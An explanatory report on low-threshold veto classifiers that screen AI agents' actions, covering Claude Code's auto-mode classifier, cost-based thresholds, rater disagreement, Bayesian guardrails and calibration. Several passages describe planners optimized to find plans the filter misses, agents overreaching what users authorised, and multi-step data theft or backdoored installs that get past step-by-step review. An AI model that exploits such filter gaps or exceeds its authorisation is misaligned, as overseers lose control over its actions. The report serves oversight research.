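# Low-threshold veto classifiers and plans optimized against them

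## What is a low-threshold veto classifier, and why would anyone want one?

A low-threshold veto classifier is a machine-learning model that checks proposed actions before they take effect. It estimates the chance that a person would object to each action, and blocks the action if that chance exceeds a very low threshold, such as one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. This blocks many harmless actions, which designers accept because they want the classifier to let through almost no harmful ones. The idea comes from theoretical work on AI safety. Robotics has closely similar mechanisms, and commercial coding tools have had them since 2026.

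A *planner* is any process that generates candidate plans and picks one by a goal score. It can be a search algorithm or a trained model such as a coding agent. The classifier gives each plan a *score* between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks plans that score above the *threshold*, so a low threshold is stricter than a high one. A *miss* is a harmful or objectionable plan that the filter accepts, and the miss rate is the share of such plans that it accepts. A *false alarm* is an acceptable plan that the filter blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable plans that it blocks. The *base rate* is the share of proposed plans that are harmful before any filtering.

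Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a filter of roughly this kind in its "auto mode", which Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that could do serious damage, such as shell commands, go to a classifier before they run. The classifier's first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking", which has the effect of a low threshold. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's own sessions, this stage had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. On 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted, it had a miss rate of 6.6%. A second stage then reasons at more length about the actions the first stage flagged. Adding it made the usual trade-off, cutting false alarms to 0.4% but raising misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases.

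The simplest way to continue after a classifier blocks an output is *rejection sampling*, which means drawing new candidates until one passes. Ziegler describes this procedure in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). He was discussing the filter from *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), which was built to keep injuries out of machine-written stories and had a threshold well under 1%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same procedure for an AI system's actions in general. In that paper's experiments, the run ended if the filter rejected every available action.

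The base rate matters because it fixes how much danger is left after filtering. Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The share of harmful plans among the accepted ones is then

b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)·(1 − f)).

Suppose one plan in a hundred is harmful, and the filter misses 1% of the harmful plans and blocks a quarter of the acceptable ones. Then about one accepted plan in 7,400 is harmful, and rejection sampling needs about 1.35 draws per accepted plan. That is a large reduction in harmful plans for little extra sampling. But m and f depend on the source of the plans, so these numbers may not hold for a different source, especially a planner that searches for plans the filter accepts.

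### Why accept the false alarms

Many fields treat one kind of error as far worse than the other. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, note that missing a cancer is much worse than alarming a healthy patient, and that missing a bomb is much worse than searching an innocent passenger. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is most likely legitimate. A veto classifier applies the same reasoning to plans, because blocking a good plan loses a little time or value, while accepting a catastrophic one could cause an enormous and permanent loss.

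The filter is a learned model because having a person check each output can be too expensive or too slow. Ziegler and colleagues note that a developer might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions in use. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) considers a setting where overseers can label catastrophic behaviour beforehand, but there is no time to ask them while the system is acting.

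People also do this job poorly, and they get worse with repetition. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and swapped one routine permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so an engineer guarding a live database would presumably do better. But the gap is still large, and it suggests that the realistic alternative to a veto classifier is often a person too bored to check each command before approving it.

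### The cost-based threshold

How low should the threshold be? Let p be the probability that a plan is bad, L the loss if a bad plan goes ahead, and B the benefit if a good one does. Elkan recommends measuring everything from one fixed baseline, the state of affairs before the decision. Blocking the plan then has value zero. Accepting it has an expected value of (1 − p)·B − p·L. The filter should veto when the expected loss is bigger than the expected benefit:

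p·L > (1 − p)·B

Collecting the terms in p gives p·(B + L) > B, and so

p > B / (B + L).

Ling and Sheng derive the same expression with the cost of a false alarm in place of B and the cost of a miss in place of L. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be measured in dollars, hours or any other unit.

If a plan's success would bring a benefit B and its failure would do 9,999 times as much harm, the threshold is B / (10,000·B), or 0.0001. A plan with a 0.0002 chance of being bad is 99.98% likely to be fine, but the filter should still block it, because accepting it would lose about B on average. A threshold of one in ten thousand therefore needn't reflect timidity, since ordinary expected-value reasoning recommends it when the possible harm is this much larger than the benefit.

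The derivation assumes that a block leaves things as they were, which is often false. Let v be the value of whatever happens after a block, on the same scale as B and L. The same algebra then gives a threshold of (B − v) / (B + L). If rejection sampling quickly finds another safe plan that is 99% as good, v is 0.99·B and the threshold in the example drops from one in ten thousand to one in a million. Quick retries are therefore a strong reason to use a strict filter. The threshold rises when blocking does harm. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes in a footnote that blocking could itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback. If doing nothing has a value of −99·B, the threshold rises to one in a hundred. If doing nothing is as bad as the catastrophe, the filter should never block.

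The threshold also applies to one plan at a time, and small risks add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that in their test environment, where a run lasts up to 25 steps, a 0.1 chance of disaster at each step becomes about a 93% chance over a full run. With 10,000 accepted plans, each exactly at a threshold of 0.0001, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. This doesn't change the expected-value calculation, because the benefits add up too. But someone who agrees with Christiano that a catastrophe is an event "we are not willing to let happen even a single time" will want to limit the total risk. Keeping it below 1% across those 10,000 plans requires a threshold of about one in a million.

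The discussion so far treats p as a true probability, but the classifier produces a score, which can differ from the true probability because of how it was trained. Harmful plans are rare, so developers usually train on a set that contains far more of them than real use does. Elkan proves that the score can be corrected by multiplying its odds by the odds of the real base rate and dividing by the odds of the base rate in training. If half the training plans were harmful and one in 10,000 is harmful in use, a raw score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 0.0001. A cutoff at a raw score of 0.0001 would block plans with a real risk as low as about one in a hundred million.

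The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful to harmless plans changes between training and use, and that plans of each kind look the same as they did in training. This assumption is reasonable for a planner that simply proposes plans, but it is less likely to hold for one that searches for unusual plans.

### Conservative concepts

The cost-based threshold is old decision theory, but the idea of using something like it to restrain a powerful AI system owes much to *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital. It starts with a guessing game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to an unknown category of numbers, and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is simple. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and is more conservative, meaning that it counts fewer things as members. "All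 prime numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower again. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as narrow as possible, but it is no use for finding new members. Yudkowsky wants the learner to pick a concept that is both simple and narrow.

In his main example, an AI system sees five burritos and five other things, and must then make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the other things contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule separating the two groups does not exclude poison. The developers could add a burrito with botulinum as a negative example, but the learned rule might still permit ricin and, once they excluded that, radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, the developers are not supposed to need a list of every poison. Because all five example burritos were harmless, a rule that stays close to them should exclude poisoned ones even if nobody thought of poison.

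*Conservative planning* extends this idea from the product to how it is made. To make a burrito, a conservative planner buys ingredients at a shop and cooks them rather than building nanomachinery to assemble it, even if the nanomachinery would work better. If an unusual step has real advantages, the system could flag it and ask the user.

A reader commenting on the entry suggested that a conservative concept is just a simple classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives, and wrote a loss function that weights them a hundred times as heavily as false negatives. (The entry counts burritos as the positives, so its "false positive" is what this report calls a miss.) If we ignore the loss function's simplicity term and assume equal numbers of good and bad plans, the cost formula gives a low threshold of 1/101 for that weighting.

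The reply in that discussion was that the description leaves out the hard part, which is that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. This seems right, and it limits what a low threshold can do. A classifier trained without examples of ricin may give the ricin burrito a score of 0.00001, which no sensible threshold will catch. A low threshold helps only if uncertainty raises the score, so the protection Yudkowsky had in mind requires a score that rises when a plan is unfamiliar. The Alignment Research Center sketches one way to do this, in which a weaker but trusted AI system reviews a stronger one's plan and flags as potentially catastrophic any part it cannot understand.

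Christiano (2016) doubted that anyone needed to build conservatism in by hand. In a comment on the burrito problem, he separated two cases. In the first, developers hope that the system will extend the concept "burrito" to new situations as they intended, and he felt "hopeless" about that. In the second, a burrito is whatever some judging process would call a burrito given enough time, developers can run that process, and they only want the system to avoid mistakes. The system then earns reward for things the process approves. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the system will learn it and use it unprompted, because sticking to definite burritos is a good way to earn reward.

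Yudkowsky asked in reply whether this assumed a tamper-proof rating machine that would catch poisons unknown to its builders. Christiano thought the disagreement was about how capable the judge has to be. If it needs to be only modestly more capable than the burrito-maker, the problem looks manageable. A judge that checks 1% of outputs can use fifty times the resources on each check that the maker uses on each output, and still use only half as many resources overall. If the judge must be extremely powerful, he agreed that building it looks tough. He thought the milder case was more likely but said he wasn't certain.

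His argument holds only to the extent that the judge is accurate. The reward that teaches a system to make only definite burritos would also teach it to make whatever the judge wrongly approves. Yudkowsky gave a similar warning about his own proposal, writing that under strong enough optimization, even a simple and conservative concept might include some dangerous instances, and the search would select for them.

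### Three ways to connect a planner to a filter

How much plans are optimized against the filter depends on how the planner and the filter are connected. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) contains all three main arrangements. Its filter, a "shield", is computed from a formal safety rule, not learned. In one example, the shield controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and up to two litres can flow in each second, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

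**The planner has no information about the filter.** It proposes an action, and the shield replaces the action with a safe one if it is unsafe. The learning agent, in the paper's words, "does not even need to know that it is shielded". Ziegler's story filter also worked this way, since his team left the text generator unchanged and only screened its output. Nothing has pushed the planner toward unsafe plans the filter misses, so error rates measured on its ordinary plans are a fair guide to how well the filter will work.

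**The planner searches only the plans that the filter allows.** The shield removes the unsafe actions, and the agent chooses from the rest. With a learned classifier, the planner looks for the plan with the highest goal score among those whose harm score is at or below the threshold. Any harmful plan that the classifier misses is still allowed, and the planner will choose it if its goal score is the highest.

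The difference between these two is smaller than it looks. The shielding paper also suggests that the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. A planner that ranks every plan it can think of and works down the list until one passes ends up with the best-scoring accepted plan, just as if it had searched under the constraint, even if it knows nothing about the filter. The important factor is how many candidates it gets to try. Anthropic's Claude Code limits this number. A blocked agent receives the reason and may try another route, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the tool falls back to manual approval.

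**Developers train the planner against the filter.** In the shielding paper's version, the agent receives a punishment during training each time it proposes an unsafe action, so it learns to propose fewer of them. The paper also describes a softer option, where the agent receives the reward for the safe action the shield substituted. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, so removing the shield later would be dangerous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that an agent may come to rely on a filter that corrects its actions during training.

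Training with a filter can go well. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained inside a filter converges to the best safe behaviour, provided that the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies trained with the same filter that they will be deployed with learn to "cooperate with the filter", choosing tactics that seldom trigger it.

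A low-threshold veto classifier does not meet the conditions of that proof. It deliberately restricts the planner far more than necessary, and because it is a learned model, it will miss some plans it should veto. Training that rewards a planner for getting past the classifier could produce a planner that behaves safely, or one that has learned to find the plans the classifier misses. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to rule out that an agent has learned to exploit errors in the model that estimates its risks.

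## Whose objections should count, and how plausible must they be?

Developers could train a veto classifier to predict that a plan will cause harm, that a typical person would object to it, or that at least one reasonable person might object. They have to decide which of these the classifier should predict before anyone can say that it missed a plan, because accepting the same plan can be wrong under one target and right under another.

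Training a classifier to predict harm comes closest to what designers care about, but serious harm is rare and often discovered long after the plan that caused it, so there are few examples to learn from. Objections are much easier to collect, since developers can show a plan to a few raters and take the majority's answer. However, the classifier then also learns to miss the dangers that most raters miss. Counting any reasonable objection would catch dangers that only a chemist or a member of the group at risk would recognise, but it would also block a great many harmless plans.

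For Claude Code, Anthropic chose the narrower question of whether the user authorised the action. Under this rule, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. The engineers also tried a version that received the agent's actions without the user's messages. It had the lowest miss rate of the versions they compared, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

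*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, uses a target between the user and the typical person. Its labellers infer what the user probably intended, including unstated expectations, and fill the gaps from "shared human assumptions" and the security norms of the task. This is sensible, but it works only as far as people share those assumptions.

### What the widest target costs

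Suppose that 50 people review every plan, and each of them independently objects to 2% of the harmless ones. The chance that nobody objects to a given harmless plan is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Blocking every plan that draws an objection would therefore stop about 64% of harmless plans.

In return, the filter catches dangers that most people overlook. Suppose that each reviewer has only a 10% chance of spotting what is wrong with a certain kind of harmful plan. A majority vote would almost never block such a plan, but the chance that at least one of the 50 objects is 99.5%. Developers can also choose a rule in between, as the same arithmetic shows:

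| Objections needed to block | Harmless plans blocked | Hard-to-spot harmful plans blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 26% | 97% |
| 3 | 8% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 57% |

In this example, requiring three objections instead of one removes most of the false alarms but misses about a tenth of the harmful plans that a single objection would have blocked. These figures depend heavily on the reviewers objecting independently. If all 50 reviewers disliked the same 2% of harmless plans, blocking on any objection would stop only that 2%. Real reviewers share only some of their worries, so they fall somewhere between these extremes.

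Because a classifier predicts objections instead of polling people, its threshold adds further caution. If it blocks whenever the chance of *any* objection from the 50 exceeds one in a thousand, it will block a plan even if each person has only about a one in 50,000 chance of objecting to it. With 1,000 independent reviewers instead of 50, at least one would object to practically every harmless plan. The word "reasonable" in "any reasonable person" therefore has to exclude many people or many objections, and someone has to decide which ones to exclude.

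### How far raters disagree

On contested material, raters object far more often than the 2% in that example. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. After careless raters were removed, 104 people remained, each of whom had rated every conversation. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions about possible problems. Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A cautious developer could count "unsure" as an objection too. Since about a third of raters objected on average, a rule that blocks on any objection would presumably stop nearly all of these conversations, although in-house experts considered more than 40% of the 350 benign.

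The experts didn't settle the matter either. They disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations and were usually stricter. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, found what looks like the opposite pattern with AI-generated images. They had 637 people rate 1,000 pairs of prompts and images, with at least 20 raters for each pair. Compared with this varied group, raters trained in safety policy missed many images that showed bias. But part of the gap comes from how the team picked its images. It prioritized pairs that only one or two of five trained raters had called unsafe, so the trained raters' majority verdict on those pairs was bound to be "safe".

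Raters in the image study scored how harmful they personally found an image and, separately, how harmful they thought others would find it. On average, they gave higher scores for harm to others. The same person can therefore give different labels when asked "do you object?" and "would anyone object?" Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

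Some of the disagreement followed group lines. In simulations with five-person panels, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that panels of everyone else passed. Differences between individuals were smaller. A Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving a higher personal-harm score than a White rater, where 0.5 would mean no difference. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that a majority vote can be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the raters. This is a good reason to look beyond the typical person's objections, and adding a few randomly chosen raters would not solve the problem.

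*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the actions of AI agents. A language model labelled 125 mostly difficult coding actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It called 45 of the actions safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 safe as a pragmatic one. Because a model played the reviewers, the result is weak evidence of how much real engineers would disagree, but it shows how much a single word in the description of the imagined objector can change a classifier's labels.

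Better instructions can remove some disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people judged whether conversations involved non-violent crime and were not unanimous on about 30% of them. Three language models using the same written definition were not unanimous on about 8%. Some of the human raters had misunderstood the task and filed a conversation under one category when several applied. But models with similar training may share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. A clearer definition also won't help where people hold different values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental health experts to the different normative frameworks they apply.

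All these rates come from material that researchers chose because it was provocative, ambiguous or divisive. People surely agree more about everyday plans, such as renaming a file. The rates are most relevant to plans close to a filter's threshold, where the choice of rater matters most.

Examples of a user's judgments can help a classifier predict that user's objections, but the predictions may still be far off. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 mostly borderline prompts from 0 to 100. They gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, 100 of one person's ratings and had it predict that person's other 50. Its average error was about 26 points when its examples were the group's average ratings, and about 20 when they were the person's own. An error of 20 points is still large. A classifier that predicted only its user's objections would also ignore those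 of other people the plan could injure.

Users also approve actions they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. In one condition, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. About 60% of the overreaching actions (148) then went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. A classifier trained on approvals like these would learn to allow overreach.

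### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority can outvote the member who is right. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate will be at least as high as the true probability, because the correct member's estimate is among those considered.

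The members' theories are not equally plausible in practice, so the paper replaces the committee with Bayesian inference. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the data under the theory.

The filter then ranks the theories from most to least likely. It keeps a theory if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The theories it keeps are the plausible ones, and the filter blocks an action if any of them gives a probability of harm above the threshold. A smaller α keeps more theories, which makes the filter more cautious.

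Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and imply chances of harm of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.5 respectively. With α at 0.02, the third theory is in the set and the bound is 0.5. With α at 0.05, it drops out of the set and the bound falls to 0.001. The weighted average across all three theories is about 0.015.

A filter with a threshold of 5% would accept this action if it used the average, but block it if it set α at 0.02 and used the most cautious theory. Averaging can also be the stricter method. With a threshold of 1%, a filter that used the average would block the action, while one that set α at 0.05 would accept it because it would have discarded the alarming theory.

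Let δ be the acceptable chance of failure. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound, at any time and for any action. This is because the chance that misleading data ever reduces the true theory's weight below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as its weight stays above that level, the true theory remains in the set, and the most cautious theory in the set gives at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does.

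This requires the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. Otherwise the set contains no correct theory, and its highest estimate can still be too low. Even when the condition holds, α may have to be tiny. If the true theory is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates and δ is 5%, α must be below about 0.00005. Early on, when there is little data, the set will then contain nearly every theory.

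The paper also proves a simpler bound for data that are independent draws from an unchanging source. The filter uses the single theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has more weight than any other. Another theory can then have the highest product only if it gives a higher probability of harm, so the filter's estimate is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. Its assumption about the data also fails for an agent, whose choices affect what it observes.

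If the weights are trustworthy, the average is the right number to use in an expected-value calculation like the one behind the cost-based threshold. It also gives some protection when the true theory has little weight. The average is at least as large as any one theory's weight times its probability of harm, so the true risk is at most the average divided by the true theory's weight. If the true theory has a weight of 1%, a filter that blocks whenever the average exceeds 0.0001 keeps the true risk of each accepted action to 1% or less. A very low threshold on the average can therefore give some of the protection that following the most cautious theory would give.

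### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these filters on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the 10 arms had ten random yes-or-no features, which the agent knew. An arm's average payout was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list, and each payout included random noise. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely.

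If a payout exceeded a fixed level, the bandit exploded and the run ended. The most profitable arms were therefore also the most dangerous, which the researchers intended to model a conflict between profit and safety. They did 10,000 runs of at most 25 steps for each setting. They compared the two cautious bounds with a filter that averaged over theories and an idealized filter that used the true probability of an explosion.

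Caution reduced both deaths and rewards. With α close to 0, the filter rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Riskier play earned more up to a point, but with a threshold of 0.1 and a high α, early deaths began to reduce earnings. Even the cheating filter allowed many deaths at that threshold, and it prevented nearly all deaths only when the threshold was low enough.

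At intermediate values of α, the cautious filter did about as well as plain averaging, though sometimes with less reward and more deaths. But the game suited averaging unusually well. The researchers drew the hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent assumed, and with only 1,024 possibilities the filter could calculate every weight exactly, so the average was certain to be calibrated across many games. The cautious bound should be more useful when the prior gives the truth too little weight, which the experiment didn't test.

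A separate check, in which an agent chose arms at random with no filter, showed that summary statistics can mislead. At high values of α, the bound was above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but it was usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion. The good overall figure came from the less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters less.

### Overcaution and loopholes

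The paper leaves open how to stop such a filter from blocking far too much. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still class harmless actions as harmful. For example, data collected before next Tuesday cannot alone rule out a theory that a certain valve is safe until then and deadly afterwards. If that theory has enough weight, it will veto using the valve. The researchers suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which would at least give the system evidence about the actions it is too cautious to try.

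*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) offers a theoretical answer for a related design, a Bayesian agent that allows for the possibility of very bad outcomes it has never seen. When the agent's expected future value falls low enough, a safety trigger stops its reward-seeking policy from acting. The paper proves that this rarely happens, so the agent spends most of its time pursuing its goal. But the trigger is undecidable, so no program can always determine whether its condition is met. The proof shows that caution and usefulness are compatible in principle, but not how to build a filter that achieves both.

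The other major gap is between the exact calculations in the theorems and the estimates that a real system would use. Outside toy problems there are far too many theories to weigh one by one, so a neural network would have to estimate the weights and also find the most cautious theory each time the agent proposes an action. Neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them, so the researchers worry about agents that exploit the estimator's errors. The theorems cover an agent that picks the riskiest action it can find, because their bound holds for all actions at once, but they assume that the bound is calculated without error.

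In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is hopeful that more computing power will bring such estimates closer to the exact values, even without more data. That would make the filter safer as AI systems grow. But a more powerful agent could also use extra computing power to look for the remaining errors, and the theory doesn't show whether the estimates or the agent's search would improve faster.

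*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) continues this line of work with a guardrail for harmful events that people describe in ordinary language. The system considers several interpretations of each description so that it can err on the side of safety. It withholds a prediction if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm.) Comparing the risk with that of silence makes sense because withholding an answer can be dangerous too. But log-odds measure relative change, so a rise from one in a billion to two in a billion counts about as much as a rise from 10% to 18%.

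The paper also concedes that a definition of harm able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem alone. It argues that its own definition needn't be perfect, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis depend on it. The predictor has no goal of getting past the guardrail, but a planner with its own goal would put the same definition under much more optimization pressure.

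### Harm that nobody sees

People cannot object to harm they do not see. Suppose an agent installs a software package that contains a hidden backdoor, and raters see only an ordinary installation command. They will all approve it, and a classifier trained on their answers will give it a score near zero. That score correctly predicts that raters won't object. As with the ricin burrito, lowering the threshold won't help, and neither will adding raters who see the same command.

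Developers can instead train the classifier to predict what people would object to if they knew everything the plan would do. Someone then has to uncover the hidden consequences before labelling the training examples, a job for something like Christiano's better-resourced judge. The classifier also needs enough information to recognise similar cases. Anthropic withholds the results of the agent's commands from its classifier so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the decision. If the agent then tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

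Training on actual harm doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the data contain only the harm that someone recorded. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the records will show harm. While the recording works, both theories fit equally well, however much data there is. If the recording fails, the new data favour the wrong theory, because they come from the faulty records. With a small enough α, both theories will very probably stay in the plausible set until the recording first fails, so the filter could block an attempt to tamper with the records, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

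### Harmless steps, harmful plans

A plan can also be harmful when none of its steps is. An agent might read a customer list, compress a folder and upload an archive. Each step can be routine, but together they could amount to stealing the list. This differs from small risks adding up over many actions, because each step here could be perfectly safe on its own. A stricter threshold for single steps would block many ordinary uploads without identifying the theft.

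The filter therefore has to take earlier steps into account. Anthropic has its classifier treat a chain of commands on one line as a single action. If an agent writes a script and runs it later, the classifier evaluates what the script does. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves more generally that a filter that follows fixed rules can enforce a safety policy only if its memory can distinguish the histories that still comply from those that don't. To enforce "never upload anything after reading the customer list", it must remember whether the agent has read the list. Without that memory, it has to block every upload or risk allowing a forbidden one.

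People may also be more critical of plans than of steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of the rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted, so the gap doesn't measure how much danger people notice. Still, it suggests that labels collected one step at a time will miss most of the objections people would raise to the whole plan. Labeling whole plans could help, but agents often plan as they go, so there may be no whole plan to label at the first step.

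## Can a probability of one in ten thousand be trusted?

A filter with a threshold near 0.0001 depends on the classifier being right about a kind of event it has hardly ever seen. Developers can test whether scores this low are accurate, but they need tens of thousands of correctly labeled plans, and the result applies only to plans from the same source as the ones tested.

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. If it is calibrated, 20% of the plans it scores at 0.2 should turn out to be harmful, as should one in 10,000 of the plans it scores at 0.0001.

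### Why average calibration isn't enough

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Evaluators group a classifier's predictions into bins by its confidence in its own answers. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were correct. They then average these gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

calibration error = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

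In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, in nine guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe prompts and answers. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers. Several of the models gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%, far more than their accuracy justified. Even a guard that classifies well can be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get around safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested a newer guard and found a lower error of 8.75%.

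But a classifier can have an excellent calibration error and still be unreliable at a very low threshold. Suppose it scores 100,000 plans at 0.0001 each, which implies that about 10 are harmful, but 100 actually are. The filter then lets through ten times as many harmful plans as the scores imply. Yet the classifier's confidence that each plan is safe is 99.99% and its accuracy is 99.9%, so its calibration error is only 0.09%, about 1/160 of WildGuard's.

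The bins make this worse. With ten equal bins, plans scored at 0.0001 and at 0.05 both fall in the bin for "safe, with more than 90% confidence", so errors in one group can cancel errors in the other.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, needed a measure that takes small probabilities seriously. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, their loss is

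p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate of 0.0001 for a true probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.7, while the squared error for the same mistake is less than one in a million. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4, which suits a safety filter because underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) instead builds a calibration measure from a statistical test, so that its scale stays the same when one class is rare. Both measures still need enough data at the lowest scores, which is harder to get than a better formula.

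### How many clean trials does it take?

Suppose reviewers check n accepted plans and find none harmful. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

To support a claim of one in 10,000, reviewers need 30,000 clean trials. If they find one harmful plan, they need about 47,000 trials in total, and if they find two, about 63,000. This is a lot of work but possible. A claim of one in a million, which may be needed when retries are quick or total risk is capped, would take 3 million clean trials, far too many to check by hand.

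The trials also have to be independent. If 30,000 actions come from 300 long sessions, and whatever goes wrong in a session tends to affect all of it, the evidence may be worth little more than 300 trials. The bound would then be about 1%.

Measuring a miss rate is harder still, because every trial has to be a harmful plan. If Anthropic's classifier had caught all 52 overreaching actions in its test, that would have shown only that its miss rate was below about 6%. To show a miss rate below one in 10,000, a classifier would have to block all of 30,000 harmful plans. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to go through about 300 million ordinary plans to find that many.

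### Errors in the labels

The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful plan and never flag a harmless one. If 3 of 30,000 accepted plans are harmful, a true rate of one in 10,000, and reviewers wrongly flag one harmless plan in 1,000, they will flag about 30 harmless plans along with the 3 harmful ones. The rate estimated from their labels would then be about eleven times the true rate.

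If reviewers flag harmless plans by mistake, a more careful reviewer can recheck the 33 flagged plans. Harm that reviewers overlook is a bigger problem, because finding it would mean searching the other 29,967 plans. If reviewers notice only a share s of the harmful plans, finding no harm in n trials gives an upper bound of 3/(s·n) on the probability of harm, instead of 3/n. Reviewers who notice half of the harmful plans would need 60,000 clean trials to support a bound of one in 10,000. If they never notice a certain kind of harm, no number of trials can put an upper bound on its probability.

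Developers can estimate s by slipping known harmful plans into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. But this tests reviewers only on dangers somebody thought to include. As with the panels of raters, adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes.

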